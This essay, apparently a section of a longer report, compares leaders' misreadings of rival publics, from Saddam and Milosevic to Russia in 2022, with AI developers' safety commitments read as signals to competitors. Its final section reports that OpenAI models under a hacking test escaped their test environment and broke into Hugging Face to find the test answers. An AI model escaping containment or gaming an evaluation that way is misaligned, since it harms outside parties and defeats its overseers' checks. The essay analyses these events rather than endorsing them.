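Saddam still held this belief after the war. He thought the war over Kuwait was a basic reason Bush lost the 1992 presidential election, although American voters were mainly worried about the economy. According to a secret American report on interrogations of captured Iraqis, summarised by OODA Loop (2004), in 2003 he again expected a "casualty averse" White House to do no more than bomb.

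### Milosevic and the NATO publics

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Serbia after the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, rejected the Rambouillet agreement, which would have ended Serbian control of the province of Kosovo. In the RAND study *The Conflict Over Kosovo*, Hosmer (2001) argued that Milosevic expected the deaths of Serbian civilians and the loss of NATO pilots to turn Western publics against the war.

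Hosmer had no tapes to work from. Viktor Chernomyrdin, the Russian envoy, said after the war that when they met on 22 April, Milosevic still hoped the international public would rebel against the bombing. A week after that meeting, Milosevic told an American interviewer that NATO wasn't willing to sacrifice lives to make Serbia surrender. Senior Serbian officials, speaking anonymously after the war, said they had expected France to break with the United States as civilian deaths rose. Defeated officials have reason to describe their decision as an honest mistake, but the accounts agree, and the government behaved as if it was counting on foreign opinion to turn against the bombing. It usually confined foreign journalists to Belgrade, yet it took them around the country to see where bombs had gone astray.

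Milosevic would probably have rejected the agreement even if he had thought Western publics would support the bombing. He had built his career on defending Serbian rule in Kosovo, and giving it up without a fight might have cost him power. He also expected Russian support and a short campaign. American and British aircraft had bombed Iraq for only four days the previous December, and two Western sources had told a Belgrade journalist that the first strikes on Serbia would last three days. His belief about NATO's voters does more to explain why he held out for weeks after the bombing turned out to be neither short nor light.

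NATO governments did worry about their voters, but they responded by changing how they fought. They ruled out a ground invasion at the start and refused to bomb targets where they expected many civilian deaths. Commanders tightened the rules when a type of attack killed more people than predicted. By one account, Milosevic's commanders had promised to shoot down 10 to 20 aircraft. They shot down two piloted planes, and NATO rescued both pilots. Even if an observer was right that heavy casualties would split the alliance, they could still have been wrong to expect a split, because NATO had worked hard to avoid them.

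Milosevic also changed Western opinion himself. His forces expelled more than 860,000 Kosovo Albanians, partly because he thought a refugee crisis would make the bombing look counterproductive. The world's weak response when Croatia drove out its Serbs in 1995 may have misled him. Pictures of refugees on trains instead reminded people of the Holocaust and helped persuade wavering politicians, such as Germany's Greens, to support further attacks. One Western official wondered whether NATO could have continued the bombing for more than a couple of weeks without the expulsions. Hosmer thought NATO might have had to soften its terms if the Serbs had kept the displaced people inside Kosovo, where aid agencies and cameras could not easily reach them.

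By 28 May the Yugoslav army's information service was complaining that attacks on power and water supplies left the international public "totally indifferent". Milosevic said he accepted NATO's terms on 3 June mainly because he feared much heavier bombing if he refused.

NATO also underestimated how far Serbian opinion constrained Milosevic, so the allies were surprised when he fought. Many allied leaders had expected him to give in after a few days of bombing. Limited bombing had helped end the war in Bosnia in 1995, and he had yielded to a threat over Kosovo in October 1998. But those concessions had not required him to surrender Kosovo, which Serbs regarded as the cradle of their culture.

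That effect weakened during the war. The bombing at first rallied Serbs behind Milosevic, but after about a month they grew tired and frightened, and opposition leaders and elected officials began calling for a negotiated settlement. When he conceded, nobody demonstrated against it, not even the radical nationalists who had sworn never to let foreign troops into Kosovo. An estimate of what Serbs would tolerate could have been badly wrong in March but correct by June.

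### Soviet campaigns against Western weapons

The neutron bomb was a small nuclear weapon meant to kill Soviet tank crews with radiation while doing less blast damage to nearby German towns. After an American newspaper revealed the plan in 1977, the Soviet Union encouraged opposition to it through peace organisations, friendly political parties and letters from Leonid Brezhnev to Western leaders. Jimmy Carter postponed production in April 1978. János Berecz, a Hungarian Communist Party official, later called the campaign one of the most successful since the Second World War.

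Communist officials could reasonably conclude that protest influenced NATO, but they may have taken too much credit. Carter disliked the weapon and would not build it unless his allies first agreed to accept it. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, faced strong opposition in his own party and wanted at least one other continental European country to accept it too. Public opposition worked partly because neither leader had yet made a firm promise, so both could avoid the weapon without breaking their word.

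In December 1979 NATO announced that it would put 572 American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, starting in 1983, unless arms talks with Moscow made them unnecessary. The plan led to much bigger protests. In October 1983 hundreds of thousands of people marched in Bonn and about half a million in The Hague, and polls found that most West Germans opposed the missiles. On 22 November the West German parliament approved the deployment anyway. The first missiles arrived the next day, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks.

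The minutes of a Politburo meeting on 31 May 1983 show Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, calling for a wide effort to mobilise Western opinion against the missiles. He therefore thought the effort worthwhile, but he may have given it only a small chance of success. In his memoirs, Mikhail Gorbachev suggested that his predecessors, when they deployed their own new missiles, might have expected the peace movement to prevent Western countermeasures. He called such a calculation worse than naive. Gorbachev had been in the Politburo since 1980, so his guess is an informed one, but he had an interest in making his predecessors look foolish.

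A Soviet analyst who relied on the neutron bomb affair would have seen that the restraining effect had grown but might have missed that the binding effect had too. By 1983 NATO governments had been publicly committed for nearly four years, and giving way to Soviet pressure a second time would have looked like surrender. Helmut Kohl had also just won West Germany's election after promising to accept the missiles if the talks failed. Many people who disliked the missiles had voted for him because they cared more about unemployment.

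It is less clear that the mistake kept Moscow from reaching an agreement. The Soviet government also objected to any deal that ignored British and French missiles. In 1982 Washington and Moscow both rejected a compromise their negotiators had worked out during a walk in the woods near Geneva. If Soviet leaders had expected the protests to fail, they might have bargained harder over details and still refused the terms on offer.

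### Hanoi and American patience

North Vietnam's leaders are the best-known example of a government that read its enemy's public correctly. In 1962 the prime minister, Pham Van Dong, told the writer Bernard Fall that Americans did not like long, inconclusive wars, and that this one would be long and inconclusive. He was speaking to a Western visitor and may have wanted to discourage Washington, but he was right. Hanoi's leaders had fought the French in Indochina and seen a democracy give up a distant war. Lorell and Kelley criticised American leaders for forgetting what France had gone through there and in Algeria.

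Historians disagree about how far Hanoi planned around American opinion. They mainly dispute the aims of the Tet offensive of early 1968, which led Lyndon Johnson to seek a settlement. Hanoi's aims included breaking the American will to fight. But in *Hanoi's War* (2012) Lien-Hang Nguyen argued that Le Duan, the Communist Party's leader, was mainly gambling on an uprising in South Vietnam's cities, against the advice of more cautious colleagues. Few people in the South rose up. General Tran Do, who helped direct the offensive, later told the journalist Stanley Karnow that influencing Americans had not been the intention but had been a fortunate result.

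Bui Tin, a North Vietnamese colonel who later left the country and broke with the party, gave a different account. He told The Wall Street Journal in 1995 that the American antiwar movement had been essential to Hanoi's strategy, and that Hanoi's leaders listened to the radio every morning to follow the movement's growth. He wasn't one of those leaders and spoke after he had turned against them. But his account is compatible with Tran Do's, since a government can follow protests closely and still plan an offensive for other reasons. Tran Do's remark is more persuasive about Tet, because he didn't claim credit for the effect on American opinion when he could have.

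Hanoi also overestimated American restraint at times. It launched a large conventional offensive in March 1972, and historians generally think the approaching presidential election influenced the timing. Richard Nixon responded by mining the North's main harbour and bombing on a scale that Johnson had avoided. Most Americans supported him, and he won 49 states that November. He had already brought most American troops home, and voters who would have objected to sending soldiers back were much less worried about air strikes. A general belief that Americans were tired of the war was therefore a poor guide to what Nixon could do.

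The clearest case of a correct estimate is North Vietnam's in the winter of 1974–75. Congress had cut off money for American combat in Indochina from August 1973. Van Tien Dung, the general who commanded the final campaign, wrote in his memoir that Le Duan told the Politburo it would be hard for the Americans to jump back in now that they had left. The North then tested this by attacking Phuoc Long, a province near Saigon. It captured the province in January 1975, and no American bombers came. The North went ahead with a larger offensive and took Saigon in April.

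Dung published his account after the victory, so he may have remembered the correct predictions better than the wrong ones. But the test at Phuoc Long suggests that the leaders used an estimate of American restraint to decide how fast to move. That is harder to show for the earlier years of the war, when their commitment to reunification might have kept them fighting whatever they expected of the American public.

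### Russia's expectations in 2022

Vladimir Putin's private views about Ukrainians before the full-scale invasion of February 2022 are unknown, but the invasion plan suggests that he and his planners expected little resistance. Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues reported in a 2022 Royal United Services Institute study that Russia intended to overrun Ukraine in ten days and annex it by August. Russia sent fewer than 200,000 troops to take a country of about 40 million people.

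Greg Miller and Catherine Belton reported in The Washington Post in August 2022 that a poll for the FSB, Russia's main security service, had found in April 2021 that 84 per cent of Ukrainians would see Russian troops as occupiers and 2 per cent as liberators. The FSB still sent the Kremlin optimistic reports. Volodymyr Zelensky's low approval ratings may have made those reports easier to believe, although a voter who disliked the president could still be willing to fight for the country. After the invasion, his approval rose to about 90 per cent.

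This was mainly a mistake about what Ukrainians wanted, rather than how much their leaders cared about it. Some of Ukraine's friends made it too, so rivalry can't be the whole explanation. Scott Berrier, the head of the American Defense Intelligence Agency, told the Senate in March 2022 that he had questioned Ukrainians' will to fight and that this had been a bad assessment.

Russia also seems to have expected European voters to demand an end to support for Ukraine once energy became expensive. In May 2022 Avril Haines, who oversaw the American intelligence agencies, told senators that Putin was probably counting on this. In September he publicly threatened to cut off all energy supplies if Western governments capped prices, and Russia stopped sending gas through its main pipeline to Germany. Haines was drawing an inference, and a threat doesn't show what Putin expected. But it is hard to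 explain why Russia would give up its best gas customers unless it hoped for some political return.

European voters did not force their governments to change course that winter. In a European Parliament poll published in December 2022, 74 per cent of EU citizens approved of the Union's support for Ukraine. Governments were still under pressure, and had set aside more than €600 billion to protect households and firms from energy prices. Mild weather also eased the pressure. As in the Kosovo war, the side under pressure acted to keep its public from having to choose between the policy and the sacrifices it might require.

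The expectation looks more reasonable over a longer period. In 2023 Slovaks elected a government that ended military aid from the country's own stocks, and the US Congress delayed a large aid package for about six months before passing it in April 2024. Putin was partly right if he expected Western support to weaken eventually, but wrong if he expected it to collapse in the first winter. No public evidence shows which he believed.

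### What the West expected of Russians

Some Western leaders spoke as if Russians would press Putin to stop. On the day of the invasion of Ukraine, Joe Biden said that sanctions would take time and would ensure "the people of Russia know what he's brought on them". A few days later Bruno Le Maire, the French finance minister, predicted that sanctions would make Russia's economy collapse and that its people would suffer.

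These statements are poor evidence of private beliefs. Sanctions could also reduce the money and parts available to Russia's army, so a government had reason to impose them even if it didn't expect Russian public opinion to sway Putin. Not all Western officials expected him to back down. William Burns, the director of the CIA and a former ambassador to Moscow, told Congress in March 2022 that Putin was likely to double down regardless of his losses.

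Putin's own behaviour is better evidence of how far Russian opinion constrained him. In September 2022 he announced the mobilisation of 300,000 men. Police detained more than 2,000 protesters, and hundreds of thousands of people left the country. The Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, found that his approval fell from 83 per cent in August to 77 per cent in September. He carried out the mobilisation anyway but did not order another on that scale in the following years. The government instead offered volunteers large bonuses, apparently to avoid repeating an unpopular measure. In 2024 it doubled the federal payment for signing a contract to 400,000 roubles, several times the average monthly wage.

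Western observers who expected mobilisation to hurt Putin at home were therefore partly right. Public opinion affected how he found soldiers but did not make him end the war, even though Western governments estimated that about a million Russian soldiers had been killed or wounded by mid-2025. The most dangerous challenge to his rule came in June 2023 from Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner mercenary company, who thought the army was fighting the war badly and sent his men towards Moscow. A foreign government watching only for antiwar protests would have overlooked him.

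Polls taken in wartime Russia are informative, but their totals may be unreliable. People may hide their opposition because the law punishes criticism of the army, and the earlier list experiment suggested that some did. Opponents of the war may also refuse to answer. Levada, which interviews people face to face, says about as many agree to take part as before the war. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the same kinds of people agree. Telephone polls often reach fewer than one in ten of the people they call. Changes between polls that use the same method are probably more reliable than any single figure, unless people have also become more or less afraid.

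Russian opinion can look like a restraint on Putin or like permission to continue the war, depending on how the question is worded. In August 2025 Levada found that 66 per cent of Russians wanted peace talks and only 27 per cent wanted to continue the fighting, but 78 per cent still supported the army's actions. In October 2023, 70 per cent said that they would support Putin if he ended the conflict that week, but only 34 per cent would if he also gave back the annexed territory. Many Russians seem willing to accept whatever Putin decides about continuing the war, but he might find it harder to win their support for giving up land. If these answers are honest, a Western government that relied on the wish for peace talks would overestimate the public pressure on him to end the war and miss the constraint on returning territory.

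### Which crises become cases

The most common error in these cases is to overrate how far public opinion restrains a rival, but the cases are weak evidence of how common that error is in general. Suppose leaders face 100 crises. They overrate the restraint on their rival in 20, of which 10 lead to war. They underrate it in another 20, of which 1 leads to war, and judge it correctly in 60, of which 6 lead to war. A historian who studies only the 17 wars will find overrated restraint in 59 per cent of them, although leaders overrated it in only 20 per cent of all the crises.

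Correct estimates that prevent a war attract much less attention. In October 1998 Milosevic agreed to reduce his forces in Kosovo and accept unarmed monitors. Richard Holbrooke, the American negotiator, thought he did so partly because he believed NATO would bomb. If so, he judged correctly that Western opinion would not prevent an attack, and there was no war that autumn. The agreement is now mostly remembered as background to the war that began five months later. Errors that make a leader too cautious are even harder to find, because they may never produce a crisis.

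Defeat also makes a government's private discussions more likely to become public. Historians can hear Saddam discussing American elections because the United States overthrew him, and Milosevic's aides explained their mistakes after losing. Nobody has captured the records of American meetings about Iraqi opinion or of NATO meetings about Serbian opinion. Leaders who correctly bet on how a rival's public would react have usually kept control of their papers, and Vietnam still restricts access to many of its party records. Public accounts of the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, and of the strikes on Iran that June, consist largely of speeches and briefings, so it is too early to judge from them what the leaders believed.

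The cases also aren't independent. Saddam, Milosevic and Hanoi were all judging the United States or its allies. Hanoi was fighting the Vietnam war, and Saddam and Milosevic knew how it had ended. The American public's loss of patience with that war may have encouraged several later governments to expect the same in their own conflicts.

| Direction of error | Observer and rival | Evidence of the belief | Rival's actual constraint | Outcome |
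|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrated restraint | Saddam on the United States, 1990–91 | Taped meetings | Congress and public divided, but Bush willing to fight | Iraq driven out of Kuwait |
| Overrated restraint | Milosevic on NATO, 1999 | Interviews, envoy's and officials' later accounts | Opinion limited targets and methods | Milosevic conceded after ten weeks of bombing |
| Overrated restraint, through misread opinion | Russia on Ukraine, 2022 | Invasion plan, press reports on the FSB | Most Ukrainians supported resistance | Long war |
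| Probably overrated restraint | Soviet leaders on Western Europe, 1983 | Politburo minutes, Gorbachev's guess | Large protests, but governments already committed | Missiles deployed |
| Probably overrated restraint | Hanoi on the United States, 1972 | Timing of the offensive | Voters opposed to sending troops, tolerant of bombing | Heavy American bombing |
| Overrated restraint at first, less clear later | Russia on Europe, from 2022 | Threats, gas cuts, American intelligence | Energy prices hurt, but governments paid subsidies | Most support for Ukraine continued |
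| Possibly overrated restraint | Western leaders on Russia, 2022 | Public statements only | Opinion discouraged a second mobilisation | Russia kept fighting |
| Underrated binding | NATO on Milosevic, 1999 | Expectation of a quick surrender | Yielding without a fight might have cost him power | Longer war than NATO expected |
| Roughly right | Soviet leaders on the neutron bomb, 1977–78 | The campaign, a Hungarian official's later praise | Carter and Schmidt uncommitted and under pressure | Production postponed |
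| Right | Hanoi on the United States, 1974–75 | Dung's memoir, the test at Phuoc Long | Congress had banned spending on combat | Hanoi took Saigon |

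## AI developers' public safety commitments as signals to rivals

Customers, employees, investors and regulators can punish an AI developer for a decision, much as voters can punish a government. Some developers have made safety commitments that these groups could hold against them. These are published promises to test, delay, restrict or stop under stated conditions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first broad set, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

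Researchers have no equivalent of Saddam Hussein's tapes for AI companies. Most evidence of what these companies believe about each other comes from explanations they published knowing that rivals and regulators would read them.

### What a rival has to believe

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, can each release a new model now or wait three months for safety tests. Alder has publicly promised to wait. Birch rates the outcome at 6 if both wait, 2 if both release, 4 if it releases alone and 0 if it waits alone. If Birch thinks Alder will wait with probability p, its expected value is 6p from waiting and 2 + 2p from releasing, so it should wait only if p is above 0.5. Without the promise, Birch might have put that probability at 0.3 and released its model.

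But Birch may care more about sales and less about accidents. If it rates releasing alone at 9, releasing is worth 2 + 7p, which is more than 6p whatever p is. In that case, Alder's promise can't persuade Birch to wait. Birch learns only that it may have the market to itself for three months.

Birch also has to judge whether Alder will keep its word. Suppose waiting would lose Alder 5 in sales, while breaking the promise would bring an audience cost of 8 if outsiders noticed. If the chance of detection is 50 per cent, the expected penalty is 4, which is less than the lost sales, so Alder will release. It would keep the promise only if the chance of detection was above 62.5 per cent.

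### Who could punish a broken promise

Customers could take their business elsewhere if a company broke a safety promise, but they may also punish it for keeping one. Anthropic runs filters to stop Claude from helping people make chemical or biological weapons, and these sometimes block harmless questions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision of Anthropic's policy, mentioned in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that staff had to deal with customers' complaints about this. Investors may be even less patient with a promise that delays a product.

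Employees are better placed than customers to see whether an AI company keeps its safety commitments. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team studying how to control AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, left the following May, saying that management had no intention of giving it the promised resources. Fortune (2024) reported that he joined Anthropic the same month and that OpenAI disbanded the team. An AI company that breaks a promise can lose experts to a rival, a risk that national leaders rarely face from angry voters.

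SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. But a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a company that finds a promise inconvenient has good reason to rewrite it rather than break it.

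Competitors can also sue over broken promises. In 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of betraying the organisation's non-profit mission (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Musk wanted tens of billions of dollars, Altman's removal and the reversal of OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. OpenAI replied that he mainly wanted to damage a competitor to his own company, xAI (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*). The jury sided with OpenAI (KTVU, *Live updates*), but the three-week trial exposed executives' private messages and one executive's journal.

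All these groups need to find out about a breach first. Anyone can see when a company releases a model, but outsiders can't easily see how well it protects the model from theft or what it does with unreleased models. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to show unredacted risk assessments to at least 200 employees and to hire outsiders about once a year to check whether it had followed its main procedures. These measures make it more likely that someone will notice a breach, but the annual check doesn't cover whether the models are safe.

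### How companies differ from states

In Fearon's model of a crisis, each leader answers to one public, which dislikes retreat. An AI company answers to several audiences that want different things, so a delay that pleases its safety researchers may anger its investors. A rival that hears mainly from the researchers could overestimate how tightly a promise binds the company, just as an ambassador who talks only to professors can overestimate the importance of protests.

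Companies can also rewrite their promises. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, and few voters would take a prime minister's pledge about an island seriously if it had been revised that often. Many of the changes were clarifications, and some added outside scrutiny. But on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated a stricter set of safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security part so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of people misusing the model, and that few employees could steal it. This may have been sensible, but a rival that had read only the previous version would have overestimated what Anthropic had promised.

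Rivals in this industry also work together. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and Google owns part of Anthropic while competing with it. Six large companies share some safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, listed other possibilities, including an agreement to pause development if a model crossed a danger threshold. But two companies that agree to hold back their products may look like a cartel, and Felstead argued that even an unfounded fear of an antitrust case could deter them. AI companies therefore have more reason than governments, which can sign treaties to limit missiles, to publish separate promises and hope that their rivals respond.

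### The first study of these signals

*Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, was the first detailed attempt to apply the theory of costly signals to AI developers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published it in October 2023. Besides tying hands and sinking costs, the paper covered two kinds of signal that Kai Quek had distinguished in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. With instalment costs, the sender bears the costs later, as when a company accepts years of checks on how it uses its chips. With reducible costs, the sender bears them at once but can recover some of the money. For example, a company that pays for research into how its models work may end up with a better product.

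Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compared how OpenAI and Anthropic had released their models. In March 2023, OpenAI published a long account of GPT-4's risks, which they thought was useful to researchers but largely failed as a signal that the company cared about safety. Four months earlier, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, intending it as a low-key research preview. Its success alarmed competitors, and Google created a fast track for approving AI products. Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similar. The three thought this showed that Anthropic was willing to give up revenue to avoid a rush to release products.

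Anthropic's restraint doesn't seem to have reassured OpenAI. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI staff had heard rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic, and that their leaders then told them to launch one within weeks. If those rumours prompted the decision, OpenAI hurried to beat a company that was deliberately waiting. Anthropic had not publicly promised to wait, so its decision was expensive but gave OpenAI little evidence that it was holding back.

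In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model more openly. According to CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*, the company published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners, because the model was so good at finding ways to break into computer systems. Rivals could see that Anthropic was giving up sales, but they also learned that such a model was possible, which may have given them a reason to hurry.

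*Decoding Intentions* also caused a dispute at OpenAI, because Toner was on its board. Mowshowitz (2023), a blogger who follows the industry, quoted a New York Times account of an email in which Altman said he had reprimanded her. Altman thought the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Toner defended it as an academic paper. Mowshowitz thought it too obscure to carry much weight and doubted that Altman believed otherwise.

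Altman then tried to remove Toner from the board. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relayed a New Yorker report that Altman had misrepresented some directors' views to the others. Altman called his approach ham-fisted but denied being manipulative. The board dismissed him in November 2023 and reinstated him less than five days later, under pressure from staff and Microsoft. The directors had other complaints about him, so the paper was at most one cause of the dismissal. If Altman meant what he wrote, he thought a regulator's opinion of OpenAI's safety record could hurt the company. That is evidence of how constrained he felt, but it doesn't show what he thought constrained Anthropic.

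### Promises that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its 2018 charter, saying it would stop competing with and start helping any careful project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI would presumably decide whether a rival met that description.

Later clauses mostly allow a company to do less if its rivals are careless. The first version of Anthropic's policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception so that it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, though it would also press the American government to act. Google DeepMind warned in February 2025 that whether it adopted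 some measures might depend on whether others did.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI does not appear to have publicly invoked the clause.

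A conditional promise can discourage a rival from starting a race to the bottom, although critics saw the clause as permission to join one. The version of Birch that cares mainly about sales rated releasing alone at 9, both companies waiting at 6 and both releasing at 2. If Alder would respond to a careless release by immediately releasing its own model, Birch would end up with something close to 2 instead of 9, and would do better to wait.

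OpenAI's clause is poorly suited to this purpose, because the checks and the public announcement would slow its response. Those steps do make sense as a way to avoid loosening safeguards by mistake, which is also a real danger. Companies know little about each other's safeguards, and "comparable" has no agreed meaning. One company might wrongly decide that a rival had weakened its safeguards and lower its own standards, and the rival might then lower its standards too.

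### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still publicly promised not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. It dropped the promise on 24 February 2026 but kept its existing safeguards. The new policy separated the measures the company would take whatever its rivals did from those it thought the whole industry needed.

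When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it said it had hoped in 2023 that competitors would copy its policy. OpenAI did so in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic had also hoped that evidence of a dangerous capability would persuade companies and governments to act together, but the evidence turned out to be ambiguous. Claude did so well on quick tests of biological knowledge that Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower studies, including a large laboratory trial, didn't show that it was high. Meanwhile, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the strictest security requirements alone.

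Anthropic was right about how its rivals would respond to the document, but publishing a framework requires much less of a company than pausing, so their response was weak evidence that they would also pause. The company's main argument for the revision was that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so its view of how rivals would respond was a prediction.

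Karnofsky, who stressed that he was speaking for himself, was more blunt. He didn't believe such a policy would make any leading AI company slow down significantly on its own, and he thought some companies not far behind the leaders would see another's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He therefore rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both held back. People at leading developers rarely state a second-order belief this directly. But he didn't name the companies or say how he knew, and he had been pushing for the change for about a year.

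Karnofsky also described a problem with the old promise that Fearon's model leaves out. Anthropic itself judged whether a model had crossed a threshold, and announcing that it had could have forced the company to pause. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that its models were still below the line, although he didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions. A prime minister who promises to fight if foreign troops land can't easily deny that they have landed. When whoever makes a promise also judges whether its conditions apply, a heavier penalty for breaking it may simply encourage them to judge in their own favour.

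Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. If both companies would slow down together, each is waiting for an assurance that the other hasn't given. But blaming a rival's speed is also convenient for a company that doesn't want to slow down, so these statements are weak evidence of what either company would do.

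Some promises in Anthropic's new policy depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will match their overall level of protection and delay until it does. This second promise requires good information about every relevant competitor, so one secretive company could keep it from ever applying. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, though not necessarily to delay.

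### What loosening the promise cost

Anthropic lost the trust of some of the people who follow AI safety most closely. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), also by Mowshowitz, reported that many of them thought the company had broken its word. Some had concluded that every developer's safety commitments were worthless. If that view spreads, other companies will also find it harder to make credible commitments.

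Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including for the reason it gave, but he accepted that the company was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favourably. They preferred an honest policy to a promise they already doubted Anthropic would keep, and they valued its new public reports on risk. Their main worry about rivals was that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything comparable.

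There is little public evidence that customers, investors or large numbers of employees punished Anthropic for the change. Any effect would be hard to isolate, because the company was publicly arguing with the Pentagon about military uses of Claude in the same week. Google also faced no obvious penalty in a dispute over its commitments. In August 2025, 60 British members of parliament accused Google DeepMind of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without full safety information, in breach of a pledge it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

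These examples may understate the penalty for breaking a promise outright, since companies that expect to be punished can rewrite the promise first, as Anthropic did. But a rival deciding whether to believe a promise should worry as much about it being rewritten as about it being broken. If Alder can withdraw its promise and face only a few days of bad publicity, Birch has little reason to wait.

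### Joint promises and the measurement of progress

In November 2026 The Next Web reported, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, that six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. According to the article, the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

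A company that skips an outside test could say the test wasn't appropriate, so rivals would struggle to show it had broken its promise. The promise to share alerts may be more useful, because a company that learns of a serious incident from a rival can judge it before rumours spread. The call does little to settle promises that depend on what competitors do, since Google and Meta didn't sign it. OpenAI's clause could apply if any developer, signatory or not, released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Google and Meta belong to the Frontier Model Forum, however, so they haven't rejected cooperation altogether.

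Companies that wanted to slow down together would also need a way to measure each other's progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published on 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in what models can do, although he still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. He also said that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. If Kaplan is right, a rival that relied on those estimates could have been badly wrong about how Anthropic was improving its models, and an agreement to limit training computation might leave much of the companies' progress unrestricted. Limits based on test results would avoid that problem, but companies would have to agree on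 what the results meant, which Anthropic had found difficult even with its own models.

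## How AI developers read one another after public safety incidents

When an AI system causes harm in public, its developer's rivals have to guess how the developer will respond. They may overestimate or underestimate how much it will slow down, explain what happened or tighten its safeguards. No published study appears to measure these expectations. The public evidence consists mainly of what companies said and did during a run of incidents in the second half of 2026, and it shows little about what they believed about each other.

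### How to recognise a misreading

Suppose one of Alder's models breaks into another company's computers and newspapers report it. Birch expects Alder to postpone its next release by ten weeks, but Alder postpones it by only four. Birch has overestimated the delay, but it may not have overestimated Alder's sensitivity to public opinion. Alder may have spent three weeks on repairs it would have made even without the publicity, and the outcry may have added one. If Birch expected nine weeks of repairs and one week for the outcry, it estimated the effect of the outcry correctly and overestimated only the repairs.

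Expecting a ten-week delay, Birch might take longer over its safety tests because nobody is about to overtake it, or it might hurry to win Alder's customers while it can.

Birch may also tighten its safeguards without predicting anything about Alder. If it runs the same kind of tests, the accident is a warning about its own systems.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems when some of the models' safeguards were switched off. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) had attacked it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's staff found evidence in system logs over the weekend of 18 July that their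 own models were involved. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, after it had reported the attack to the FBI.

OpenAI (2026) published its account the next day. It called the incident unprecedented and said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". A rival could learn from this that OpenAI's research would slow down, but not by how much or for how long.

People at other companies mostly asked for more information. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, Forlini (2026) quoted John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had become chief scientist of a competitor, Thinking Machines, and who wanted a detailed transcript of what the models had done. Michele Catasta, the president of the software company Replit, said the industry should prepare for more such incidents. Neither man said how he expected OpenAI to respond. Schulman may have asked because he thought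 OpenAI would give way to pressure, or because he thought it would otherwise publish very little.

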